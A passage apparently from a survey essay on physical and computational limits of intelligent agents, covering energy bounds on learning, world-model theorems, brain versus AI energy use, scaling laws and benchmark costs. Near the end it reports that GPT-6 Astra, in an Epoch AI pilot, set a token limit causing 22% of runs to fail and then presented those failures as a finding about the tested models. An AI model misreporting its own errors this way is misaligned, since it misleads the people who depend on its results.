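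at room temperature. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest the same figure as a yardstick for control, but don't prove it.

By this measure, an agent that learns 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) needs to release only about 3 × 10^-9 joules, enough energy to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by a third of a millimetre.

Takahashi and Hayashi also prove that the ceiling fails if the agent is given blank memory without having to use energy to prepare it. Suppose the environment is described by the bits 1011 and the agent has a register containing 0000. A reversible operation flips each bit of the register wherever the environment has a 1, changing the register to 1011. The agent has learned four bits, and if it works slowly enough, it can release arbitrarily little heat. The energy was used earlier, to prepare the blank register. A new agent with a large empty memory could therefore learn while releasing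 almost no heat until it had to clear space.

To show how bits per joule could be reported, they compare two language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, which have about 410 million and a billion learned numbers. The larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test text, which saves 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. They estimate that training it took 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 10^21 times below the ceiling. With a test text ten times as long, the same two models would have given 1 bit per joule, so these figures can be compared only when the text length is the same. They also count bits saved in encoding, which are different from the bits that the ceiling limits.

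### Watts per intelligence

These measures count information, and an agent can have a lot of information without achieving much. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, instead divides an agent's power consumption by its intelligence I, a weighted score over a set of tasks. The main result is

watts per intelligence ≥ F k_B T ln 2 / (ατ)

where τ is the running time and F is how many times more energy the hardware uses than the Landauer limit requires. The remaining quantity, α, is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield.

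The bound holds only if α exists. Perrier argues that planning requires irreversible steps, because an agent that compares several possible futures has to merge or discard them. But a computer using Bennett's method can clear rejected plans by running backwards. The same behaviour could then need hardly any irreversible operations, and no fixed α would hold. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the assumption applies. Nobody has a value for α, so the formula doesn't give a wattage for any particular level of intelligence.

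Another theorem in the same paper relates efficiency to how improbable a change in the agent's state is. Its proof doesn't seem to work. The proof puts a lower limit on the number of irreversible operations, but this number cancels out when one divides intelligence by power.

In *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, Perrier (2026) studies reusable structures that make a whole class of problems easier to solve, and calls them algorithmic catalysts by analogy with enzymes. For agents that search through programs as Levin search does, each bit of information about the class can at most double the speed, apart from a constant factor. Storing that information takes at least F k_B T ln 2 joules per bit, unless the training data already supply it. Perrier uses these two limits to calculate how many problems an agent must solve before the catalyst has saved as much energy as it took to make.

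In Perrier's example, an agent must solve logic puzzles with 100 yes-or-no variables, whose 1,024 solutions always follow the same algebraic pattern. On hardware that uses a billion times more energy than the Landauer limit, trying every combination takes about 3.6 × 10^18 joules, or a thousand terawatt-hours. An agent that knows the pattern needs about 3 × 10^-9 joules. An agent that has seen five example solutions still lacks about 600 bits of the pattern, and storing them takes at least 2 × 10^-9 joules. Knowing the pattern saves far more energy than that on the first puzzle alone.

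Eleven well-chosen examples determine the whole pattern, and the bound on the energy needed to learn it then falls to zero. The bound has a serious weakness, because it does not count the work of extracting a pattern from data. It would also be close to zero for learning the key of a pseudorandom function from enough examples, although every known method of doing that requires an enormous search.

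Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that neither bits per joule nor watts per intelligence distinguishes useful knowledge from the rest. In a small calculation, one agent learns the single bit that determines the right action, a second memorises that bit and an irrelevant one, and a third memorises only the irrelevant bit. The third agent uses as much energy as the first but learns nothing useful. Djordjevic assumed the energy figures, so the calculation only illustrates the definition. The objection to counting bits is still fair, and Takahashi and Hayashi agree that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success. The objection is weaker against Perrier's score, which already depends on performing tasks.

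### Which energy limits matter in practice?

One objection to these physical limits is that they are so far below the energy use of real hardware that they exclude almost no design. Takahashi and Hayashi assume that current chips perform 2.5 × 10^11 arithmetic operations per joule. Each operation then uses about 1.4 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, though the true gap is smaller because an arithmetic operation involves many bits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long term. If energy efficiency improved as fast, closing a billionfold gap would take about 50 years.

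The objection holds for most designs, but not for exhaustive search. AIXItl needs about 10^33 steps per action to choose among policies of up to 100 bits that each run for 1,000 steps. Even on perfect hardware that erased only one bit per step, computing a single grasp by the parcel robot would release 3 × 10^12 joules of heat. One grasp a second would take roughly all the electricity the world generates. More efficient hardware barely helps, because a billionfold gain lets the search handle policies only 30 bits longer.

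A perfect reversible computer could avoid this heat, and it could perform 10^33 operations a second with less than a joule of energy in its circuits without exceeding the limit on speed. So physics does not strictly rule out AIXItl with 100-bit policies. But policies of 1,000 bytes would need more than 10^2400 steps per action, which Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could not finish in any realistic time.

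Agents that learn more efficiently use energy mainly for the computation that finds the knowledge, not for storing it. Pythia 1B's learned numbers fill about 1.6 × 10^10 bits at 16 bits each. Writing them over old data takes at least about 5 × 10^-11 joules by the Landauer limit, whereas training took an estimated 7 × 10^9 joules. Training used about 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations, or about 10^11 for every bit stored. Better hardware can reduce the energy per operation, and a better inductive bias can reduce the number of operations.

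Much of the energy in a real computer goes into moving data between memory and processor, and into cooling. Heat leaves through a surface. A machine twice as wide, deep and tall has eight times the components but only four times the surface area, so large computers need cooling channels throughout, or slower components.

The largest AI systems also depend on the infrastructure people can build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power, cooling, networking and data centres may become a constraint well before any fundamental limit on computation. It models this with the ratio of available computing to the amount that human-level AI would need once the software is ready. At a ratio of 2, the shortage slows progress only after human-level AI is reached. At 0.75, it also delays human-level AI. These ratios are assumptions, not forecasts.

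A mobile agent has less energy available. If the parcel robot's battery can supply 50 watts for computing, current chips can perform about 10^13 arithmetic operations per grasp. The robot could instead send its pictures to a data centre for processing, and the signals' round trip to one 1,000 kilometres away can take as little as 7 milliseconds. A rover on Mars would wait between 6 and 45 minutes for a reply from Earth, so it has to carry enough energy to make every decision that can't wait that long.

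## What internal structure must a capable limited agent have?

Limits on size, time and energy rule out complete look-up tables and exhaustive search, but many other designs remain. Some theorists argue that an agent must have a particular internal structure to perform well. They usually mean a world model, which is information inside the agent that can be used to predict how the environment will respond to actions. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby stated an early form of this claim in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

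### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome, so the best regulator makes the outcome most predictable. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates their theorem as requiring the simplest of the best regulators to be a "homomorphic image" of the system. This is roughly a coarse copy, in which each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator.

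Suppose the parcel robot needs a firm grip for heavy parcels and a gentle one for light parcels. The simplest perfect regulator always uses the same suitable grip for each kind, so its grips correspond to the kinds of parcel. If two firm grips worked equally well, a robot could also switch between them at random and still regulate perfectly, but the parcel would no longer determine the grip. The theorem excludes such robots as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it therefore covers only some good regulators, although the original theorem's title refers to all of them.

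The theorem also uses a very weak definition of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the copy may be the same for every state. If one grip works for all parcels, the simplest perfect regulator always uses that grip, and this regulator counts as a model of the parcels although it contains no information about them. The measure of success is odd too, because it depends only on how predictable the outcome is, so a robot that drops every parcel on the floor would score perfectly.

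Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as follows: under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. For example, a controller that completely cancels a steady hum must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. The principle is proved only for perfect control, which few agents need.

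Virgo and colleagues proved a version that covers every good regulator, using a different meaning of "model". They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can interpret each internal state of such an agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive.

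The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, which an observer can interpret as a permanent belief that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay there. Since the model can be as trivial as this unchanging belief, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building one. Keeping one thing steady is too easy a task to require much internal structure.

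### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues considered agents that can achieve many goals in the same environment. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions. It chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far.

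A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Each sub-goal must be met now, at the next step or eventually. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest list. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 10%, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

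The world model consists of the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can question the agent's policy can recover each of these probabilities with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true value.

The procedure relies on either-or goals. Suppose the parcel robot hits a far chute on 70% of its throws, and an observer wants to estimate this rate without watching any throws. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a left button and then hit the chute at most k times in 100 throws, or press a right button and then hit it more than k times. Each throw must be the same action from the same position, so the robot can't miss on purpose. With k = 50 a competent robot presses right, and with k = 90 it presses left. The observer raises k one step at a time and notes the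 value at which the robot switches from right to left. A perfect robot switches at k = 70, and the procedure estimates the hit rate p as (70 − 0.5)/100, or 0.695. The robot never has to throw anything, because the observer only needs to see which button it presses first for each k.

Each throw adds two sub-goals, so 100 throws and the button make a goal of depth 201. For p = 0.7, the bound falls as follows:

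| Depth of goals | Largest error if δ = 10% | Largest error if δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on deep enough goals must therefore contain an accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If the gripper fails once in a thousand attempts, the bound on the model's error at depth 201 and δ = 10% is about 0.003, three times the true probability, so the agent may act as if the gripper never fails.

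The theorem doesn't hold for agents with only immediate goals. To reach a state at the next step, a robot only has to know which action gives it the best chance. It may know that a gentle grip is better than a firm one without knowing whether the gentle grip works 20% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such goals gives no information about how large any single probability is.

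This is a strong example of a *selection argument*, which infers an agent's structure from the process that produced it. If evolution or training keeps only agents that achieve many long-term goals, the survivors must have a world model even if nobody designed one into them.

### Tests and extensions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.066 when the questions went up to depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For those with the least training, the error stayed near 0.16 at any depth, probably because the agents had not learned the probabilities more accurately than that.

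Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error still fell roughly as the bound predicts when the agents became able to handle deeper goals. But all the agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the designers built in. It did not test whether agents built without such a model acquire one.

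*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that much simpler questions are enough. The observer can ask whether the robot would rather bet on several hits in a row or on several misses. A robot that hits 70% of the time prefers three hits in a row (34%) to one miss (30%), but prefers one miss to four hits in a row (24%). Those two answers place p between 0.68 and 0.72. With questions of this kind, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

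Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below 50%. An agent that pressed each button half the time would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals refer to the hidden states, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually get into position for every throw, but it has to know the odds to choose the right button. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could do well without knowing the hidden world. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Most limited agents have deadlines, so it is unclear how much of the extension applies to them.

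### What do limits on size and time add?

These theorems are about policies, so they apply equally to a fast program, a slow one and a lookup table too large to build. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows only that the policy encodes a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that the model is located in a particular part of the machine.

In the test environment, any realistic limit on size rules out storing a separate answer for each sub-goal. There are 100 combinations of state and action, and a sub-goal can be any set of them, which gives about 10^30 possible sub-goals. But the complete model has only 2,000 probabilities, and a short planning program could calculate the answers from it.

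The theorem also implies a minimum size for the agent, by reasoning similar to Legg's for predictors. The agent's program and the short extraction program together fully describe the recovered model, so the agent's program, including whatever it has learned, can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that model. An agent too small for an accurate model of its world must therefore do badly on some deep goals. It may still succeed on the goals that matter to people, because the procedure recovers only the probabilities that the goals involve. For example, a robot that never has to do anything with the dust on the belt doesn't need a model of it.

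Limits on time can require an agent to store more than a world model. The rules of chess are already a perfect world model, but a fast player also has to store other things, such as estimates of which positions are promising. The theorem doesn't determine what these should be, and nobody has proved that the best program for a machine with limited time and memory must contain a model and a planner as separate parts. A program could also store its model in a scrambled form that no one could recognise by inspecting it.

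### Recognising an agent by what could replace it

Kosoy, in The Learning-Theoretic Agenda, proposes a way to tell from a policy alone whether it belongs to an agent. The idea is to ask whether any simpler policy does as well. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ]

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, U is a goal, and M is a reference machine that fixes the prior. A high score means that π pursues some easily described goal so well that only complicated policies can match it.

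A doorstop scores almost nothing on this measure, because "do nothing" is a very short program. A policy made of a million coin tosses takes a million bits to describe, but the goal of matching those exact tosses takes about as many, so the two nearly cancel and the score is again low. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies score low on average. No policy can score much more than the length of its own program, which is easy to prove, so a very small machine can't score high.

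The main objection is that explicit optimisers can be very short programs. A chess program with a large neural network gets a low score, because the score depends on the simplest policy that does at least as well, and exhaustive search does so in about a page of code. The same applies to most goals, because AIXItl with enormous limits is also a short program. Kosoy accepts this and regards the formula as a toy version. A realistic measure would have to count computing time as well as length, ideally using the frugal universal prior that nobody has yet found. Exhaustive search would then no longer lower the chess program's score.

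### Which structures do limits favour?

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* argues that a limited agent must compress its observations to what matters for action, because observations rarely repeat. A camera with only 1,000 black-or-white pixels can produce 2^1000 pictures. If all were equally likely, a robot that saw a billion pictures would almost certainly never see the same one twice. If it treated each picture as a new situation, it could never learn what its actions cause. To learn this, the robot has to group pictures that call for the same treatment, such as all those in which its gripper is empty.

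That part of the argument is convincing. The paper also claims that energy limits force the groups to be discrete, combinable and reusable, so that any scalable intelligence needs something like a language. This claim rests on a postulate that the complexity of a mental step can't exceed the number of bits the agent has enough energy to erase. For a brain that uses 20 watts, the Landauer limit allows about 7 × 10^21 bits to be erased each second, or nearly a billion terabytes. A limit this loose hardly forces an agent to use symbols, so the claim about language remains a conjecture.

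Another proposal is that limited agents should consist of modules, though no theorem shows that a general agent must have them. When the parts of the world hardly affect each other, as in Kosoy's compositional environments, several small models take far less space than one joint model. Designers also divide agents by function, into perception, memory and reasoning. Michael Timothy Bennett (not the physicist Bennett who worked on reversible computing) surveys several such systems in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), including NARS, which reasons on the assumption that its knowledge and resources will always be insufficient. He thinks modular hybrids can be more efficient and easier to interpret, but warns that without a theory they may be ad hoc.

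Bennett also compares search with learned approximation. Search builds a solution step by step within known rules, so its answers can be checked, but it takes a great deal of computation when there are many possibilities. Approximation adjusts a model until it roughly fits the data. It handles noise well and runs efficiently on current chips, but it is less reliable and needs many examples. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, combined the two, using search to explore sequences of moves and neural networks to estimate how likely they were to win.

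Chess shows how this combination saves time. With 30 legal moves per position, looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about 810,000 positions. The agent can then use a learned estimate of each resulting position instead of searching through the rest of the game. This saves time wherever good estimates can be learned, but it doesn't prove that every capable agent must work this way.

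### Weak constraints or short descriptions?

An agent with little experience also needs a rule for choosing among hypotheses that fit that experience equally well. AIXI prefers the shortest. Bennett prefers the *weakest*, the one that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements, and calls this Bennett's razor.

Suppose grips of 10, 12 and 14 newtons have all held the boxes so far. "Use 12 newtons" is the shorter rule, and "use anything from 10 to 14 newtons" is the weaker one. If damp boxes need at least 13 newtons, the weaker rule still includes grips that work, but a robot with the shorter rule has to learn a new rule.

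Bennett objects to favouring short descriptions because their length depends on the language, which is the reference machine problem again. What a rule permits doesn't depend on its wording. He argues that simple hypotheses succeed because natural selection favours agents that predict well with a limited vocabulary, and such agents end up using short expressions for weak constraints.

Bennett cites proofs that weak hypotheses generalise better, but the proofs apply within his own formal framework. A rule is weaker if it allows more behaviours, and that count depends on which behaviours are treated as different. Under the same rule, a robot that can adjust its grip in tenths of a newton has more permitted settings than one that adjusts it in whole newtons. A weak rule also leaves the agent to choose among the permitted actions. If only 12 newtons works, a rule that allows only 12 newtons would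 be better. The claim that all capable limited agents must prefer weak constraints is therefore a conjecture.

### Requirements drawn from biology and society

Living agents suggest three kinds of constraints. An organism has to persist as a distinct thing, so it needs a boundary that keeps out most influences but lets in food and information. Natural selection must also be able to reach its design through a series of ancestors that all survived. That is easier when offspring closely resemble their parents and small changes usually have small effects. Finally, an organism that compares plans has to respect logic and probability to some extent, or its plans will fail.

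The need for a boundary and the rules of sound reasoning seem to apply to artificial agents too, but the limits that ancestry places on living things need not. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code because they inherited it from a common ancestor, so its prevalence doesn't show that life needs that particular code. An engineer can also build a design that evolution couldn't have reached through a series of working ancestors.

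Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, offers a much longer list. It combines evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics to arrive at 23 structural requirements. To be included, a requirement must be necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the others, specific to one level of description, and supported by at least two separate traditions of research. Bakshi examines six in depth and describes the other 17 as candidates:

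| Requirement | What it demands of an agent |
|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Symbols connected to things in the world, not only to other symbols |
| Causal reasoning | Telling causes apart from correlations |
| Embodiment | Thinking shaped by the constraints of a body |
| Cultural transmission | Knowledge that accumulates over generations |
| Institutional intelligence | Reasoning spread across institutions |
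| Incentive compatibility | Modelling others who have private information and different aims |

Causal reasoning is the requirement with the best mathematical support. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. For example, a robot may know that a warning light and a jam always occur together. It can plan with that knowledge until someone removes the bulb. Then it also has to know that the light doesn't cause the jam.

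Bakshi argues for the other requirements mainly from human beings, who he acknowledges are his only example of general intelligence. His test of necessity is meant to separate what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have, but he applies it by argument rather than proof. He also makes five predictions, and for each he gives a type of benchmark and a result that would count against it.

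He defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. This definition makes some of the requirements hard to defend. With a suitable reference machine, AIXI would come close to meeting it without culture or institutions, so these can't be necessary for general intelligence as such, though they might be for an agent with limited resources. A child who learns arithmetic from a teacher avoids a search that took many generations and that few people could repeat alone. To show that a limited agent needs culture, one would have to estimate how much work culture saves and rule out ways of saving it that use fewer resources, such as copying a trained program.

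## What do brains and present AI systems show?

A human brain can learn arithmetic from a teacher, sort parcels and play chess with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and, as Takahashi and Hayashi note, about 20 watts of power. So at least one design reaches human-level generality under tight limits on space and energy. AI systems are now a second kind of example, with very different resource needs.

### How many operations does a brain perform?

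Because neurons don't do arithmetic, a brain's computing rate has to be estimated indirectly. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to match the brain at its tasks. One method counts signals at synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

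Another method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job engineers understand and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with about 10^9 operations a second. The brain is nearly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggests about 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain, if the rest of it does as much per gram. Carlsmith judged that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Copying a brain cell by cell would take far more. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates ranging from 10^18 operations a second for simplified neurons to 10^25 for a model that includes the cells' chemistry.

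The H100, a chip that many AI companies use, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and draws 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the chip matches a brain's operations per second but uses 35 times the power. His range runs from 10^13 to 10^17, though, so the brain could be anywhere from a third as efficient per operation as the chip to 3,500 times as efficient. Takahashi and Hayashi call the brain orders of magnitude more efficient than AI. That may well be true of the energy needed for a given ability, but it is much less certain for the energy needed per operation.

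### Food and the size of brains

Humans have about 86 billion neurons and gorillas about 33 billion, although a gorilla's body can be more than twice as heavy. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in 2012 that food explains the difference. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 500, a quarter of an ordinary diet. They calculated that an ape with a human's body and brain would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating raw food, which is longer than great apes usually manage. They suggested that cooking removed this limit because cooked food yields more energy per hour of eating.

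Other researchers doubt that cooking was necessary. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a smaller gut freed energy for our ancestors' larger brains, but a 2011 comparison of 100 mammal species found no such trade-off. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues found that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, after allowing for body size. That is roughly the extra energy a human brain needs, so our ancestors may have supplied it by finding more food and burning it faster.

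On any of these accounts, the calories an ape could collect in a day limited how much energy its brain could use. The brain's 20 watts is therefore not the minimum power for human-level intelligence, and it is weak evidence of the maximum that another kind of agent could use.

### Twenty years of brain power

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so running a brain for that long takes

20 watts × 175,000 hours = 3.5 megawatt-hours

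which is about what an American household uses in four months. At 10^15 operations a second, the brain would perform 6 × 10^23 operations in that time.

Training an AI model takes much more energy. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Meta reported 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours at 700 watts per chip, not counting cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 310,000 megawatt-hours.

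| | Operations | Megawatt-hours | Equivalent in 20-year brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 years | 6 × 10^23 (range 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25) | 3.5 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 1,287 | 370 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | 21,600 | 6,200 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 310,000 | 89,000 |

The comparison makes the brain look too efficient, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations. Repeating them at the H100's peak efficiency would take all the world's electricity for more than 600 million years. Most of that activity had nothing to do with selecting for intelligence, so a directed search should need far less computation, but nobody knows how much less. The 3.5 megawatt-hour figure also leaves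 out the rest of the child's body, and the parents, teachers and books the child learns from.

The figures for AI are also incomplete, because they leave out failed experiments, chip manufacturing and the human effort behind the training text. But one training run can serve everybody, while each child has to learn from scratch. If the energy used to train Grok 4 were divided among 100 million users, each user's share would be about 3 kilowatt-hours, less than a human brain uses in a week.

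Answering a short question with a trained model takes little energy. Google reported in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. An agent that works for hours uses far more, and the energy adds up across many users. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, as much power as 500 million brains use. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that their total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

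### What more computing buys

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of learned numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss is in natural units (nats), and 1.69 is the part that remains however large N and D become. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

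DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion learned numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. Training a model ten times the size on ten times the data would take a hundred times the computing and reduce that gap to 0.12. So each hundredfold increase in computing roughly halves the avoidable loss, at least over the range where the formula holds. The 
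division of computing between model size and data also matters. Chinchilla did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a network four times its size that used about the same computing on less data.

This pattern is behind Michael Timothy Bennett's complaint that gains diminish with scale. Gains measured by loss do diminish, but a small fall in loss can make the difference between failing at a task and completing it, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities appear at which loss.

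### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that, since 2012, better algorithms alone had halved the computing needed to reach a given loss on text roughly every eight months. The price of passing a particular test can fall much faster. In Chollet's ARC-AGI reasoning tests, the solver has to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first of these tests in December 2024, at an estimated $4,500 a task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, which is about 390 times cheaper.

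By September 2026 the leading models had nearly solved the harder second version too. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists scores of 95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 90% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On another test, of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

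Prices are an imperfect guide to energy use because they include profit margins and discounts. Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues measured power directly in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025). They gave a million real questions to more than 20 language models small enough to run on a personal computer, and divided each model's accuracy by the power it drew. This ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models multiplied it by about 3.1 and better chips by 1.7. The share of questions that such a model could handle rose from 23% to 71%.

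Like Goertzel's efficient intelligence, the ratio can favour a weak system. Finishing sooner also does not improve a model's ratio, because the study divides by power rather than energy. The measured gain in coverage is more useful here because it shows that small machines can now do some tasks that previously required large ones.

### A larger model or longer reasoning?

Developers can use computing power for training, which mostly happens once, or for working out each answer. In 2021 Andy Jones measured this trade-off in programs that play the board game Hex. Ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search per move. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small language model with extra time to reason could beat one 14 times as large, given the same total computing, on maths problems the small model already sometimes solved.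 The larger model did better on the hardest problems, which suggests that more training helps more than longer reasoning when a problem is beyond a system's current ability.

Some designs fall in between. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". A looped network passes data through some of its layers more than once, so it does more computation without storing more parameters.

*VentureBeat* ran a small test of this trade on real software. It planted five kinds of bug in a program of about 8,400 lines and gave each model three attempts at each, with a limit on the number of steps. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports the results:

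| Model | Step limit | Solved, of 15 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 70 | 10 | $89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 9 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 10 | $33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70 | 5 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70 | 4 | $1 |

With more steps, the cheaper Anthropic model matched the more expensive one at less than half the cost. Fifteen attempts are too few to rank the two, but the wide spread in cost is hard to attribute to chance. None of the models solved the hardest problem, in which two bugs hid each other.

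Some models' scores depend on the budget much more than others'. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that Fable 5 scored 11.8% on a test of accounting work with a limit of $1 a task and 56.4% with a limit of $50. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four points of the higher score at a cost of about $5. The two models would therefore look far apart or nearly equal depending on the limit.

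### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing to infinity in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours.

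That is roughly a century of agent time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages. Each agent therefore averaged around 40 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as a person speaks. Different groups tried to prove or disprove the claim using different approaches, and staff used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, without viscosity, in about 50 hours, and the later prompts included that solution.

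OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Willison gets the same figure by pricing 300 billion tokens at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, but those tokens cover every problem the agents attempted. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI did not publish how much energy the effort used.

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and mathematicians had already spent decades on the equations. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on a closely related problem, has asked whether drafts he put into OpenAI's coding tool helped. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the drafts, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products improved its models. The bill of a few million dollars is therefore an upper limit on the cost of this discovery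 only for someone who starts with the same model and literature.

This approach has worked less well for ordinary office work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have sent a human's work of that quality back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November and found that none met the staff standard on any task.

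The difference is probably largely due to how easily results can be checked. A computer verified the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, so ten thousand agents could make many bad attempts and lose only computing time, as in Levin search. Nobody has a program that checks whether a research plan is sensible or a chart is clear, and more attempts help much less if an agent can't recognise its best one.

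Performance on such work is still rising. Epoch AI dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. On a test of real freelance projects, the share that an AI agent completed as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% with Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

### Samples and speed

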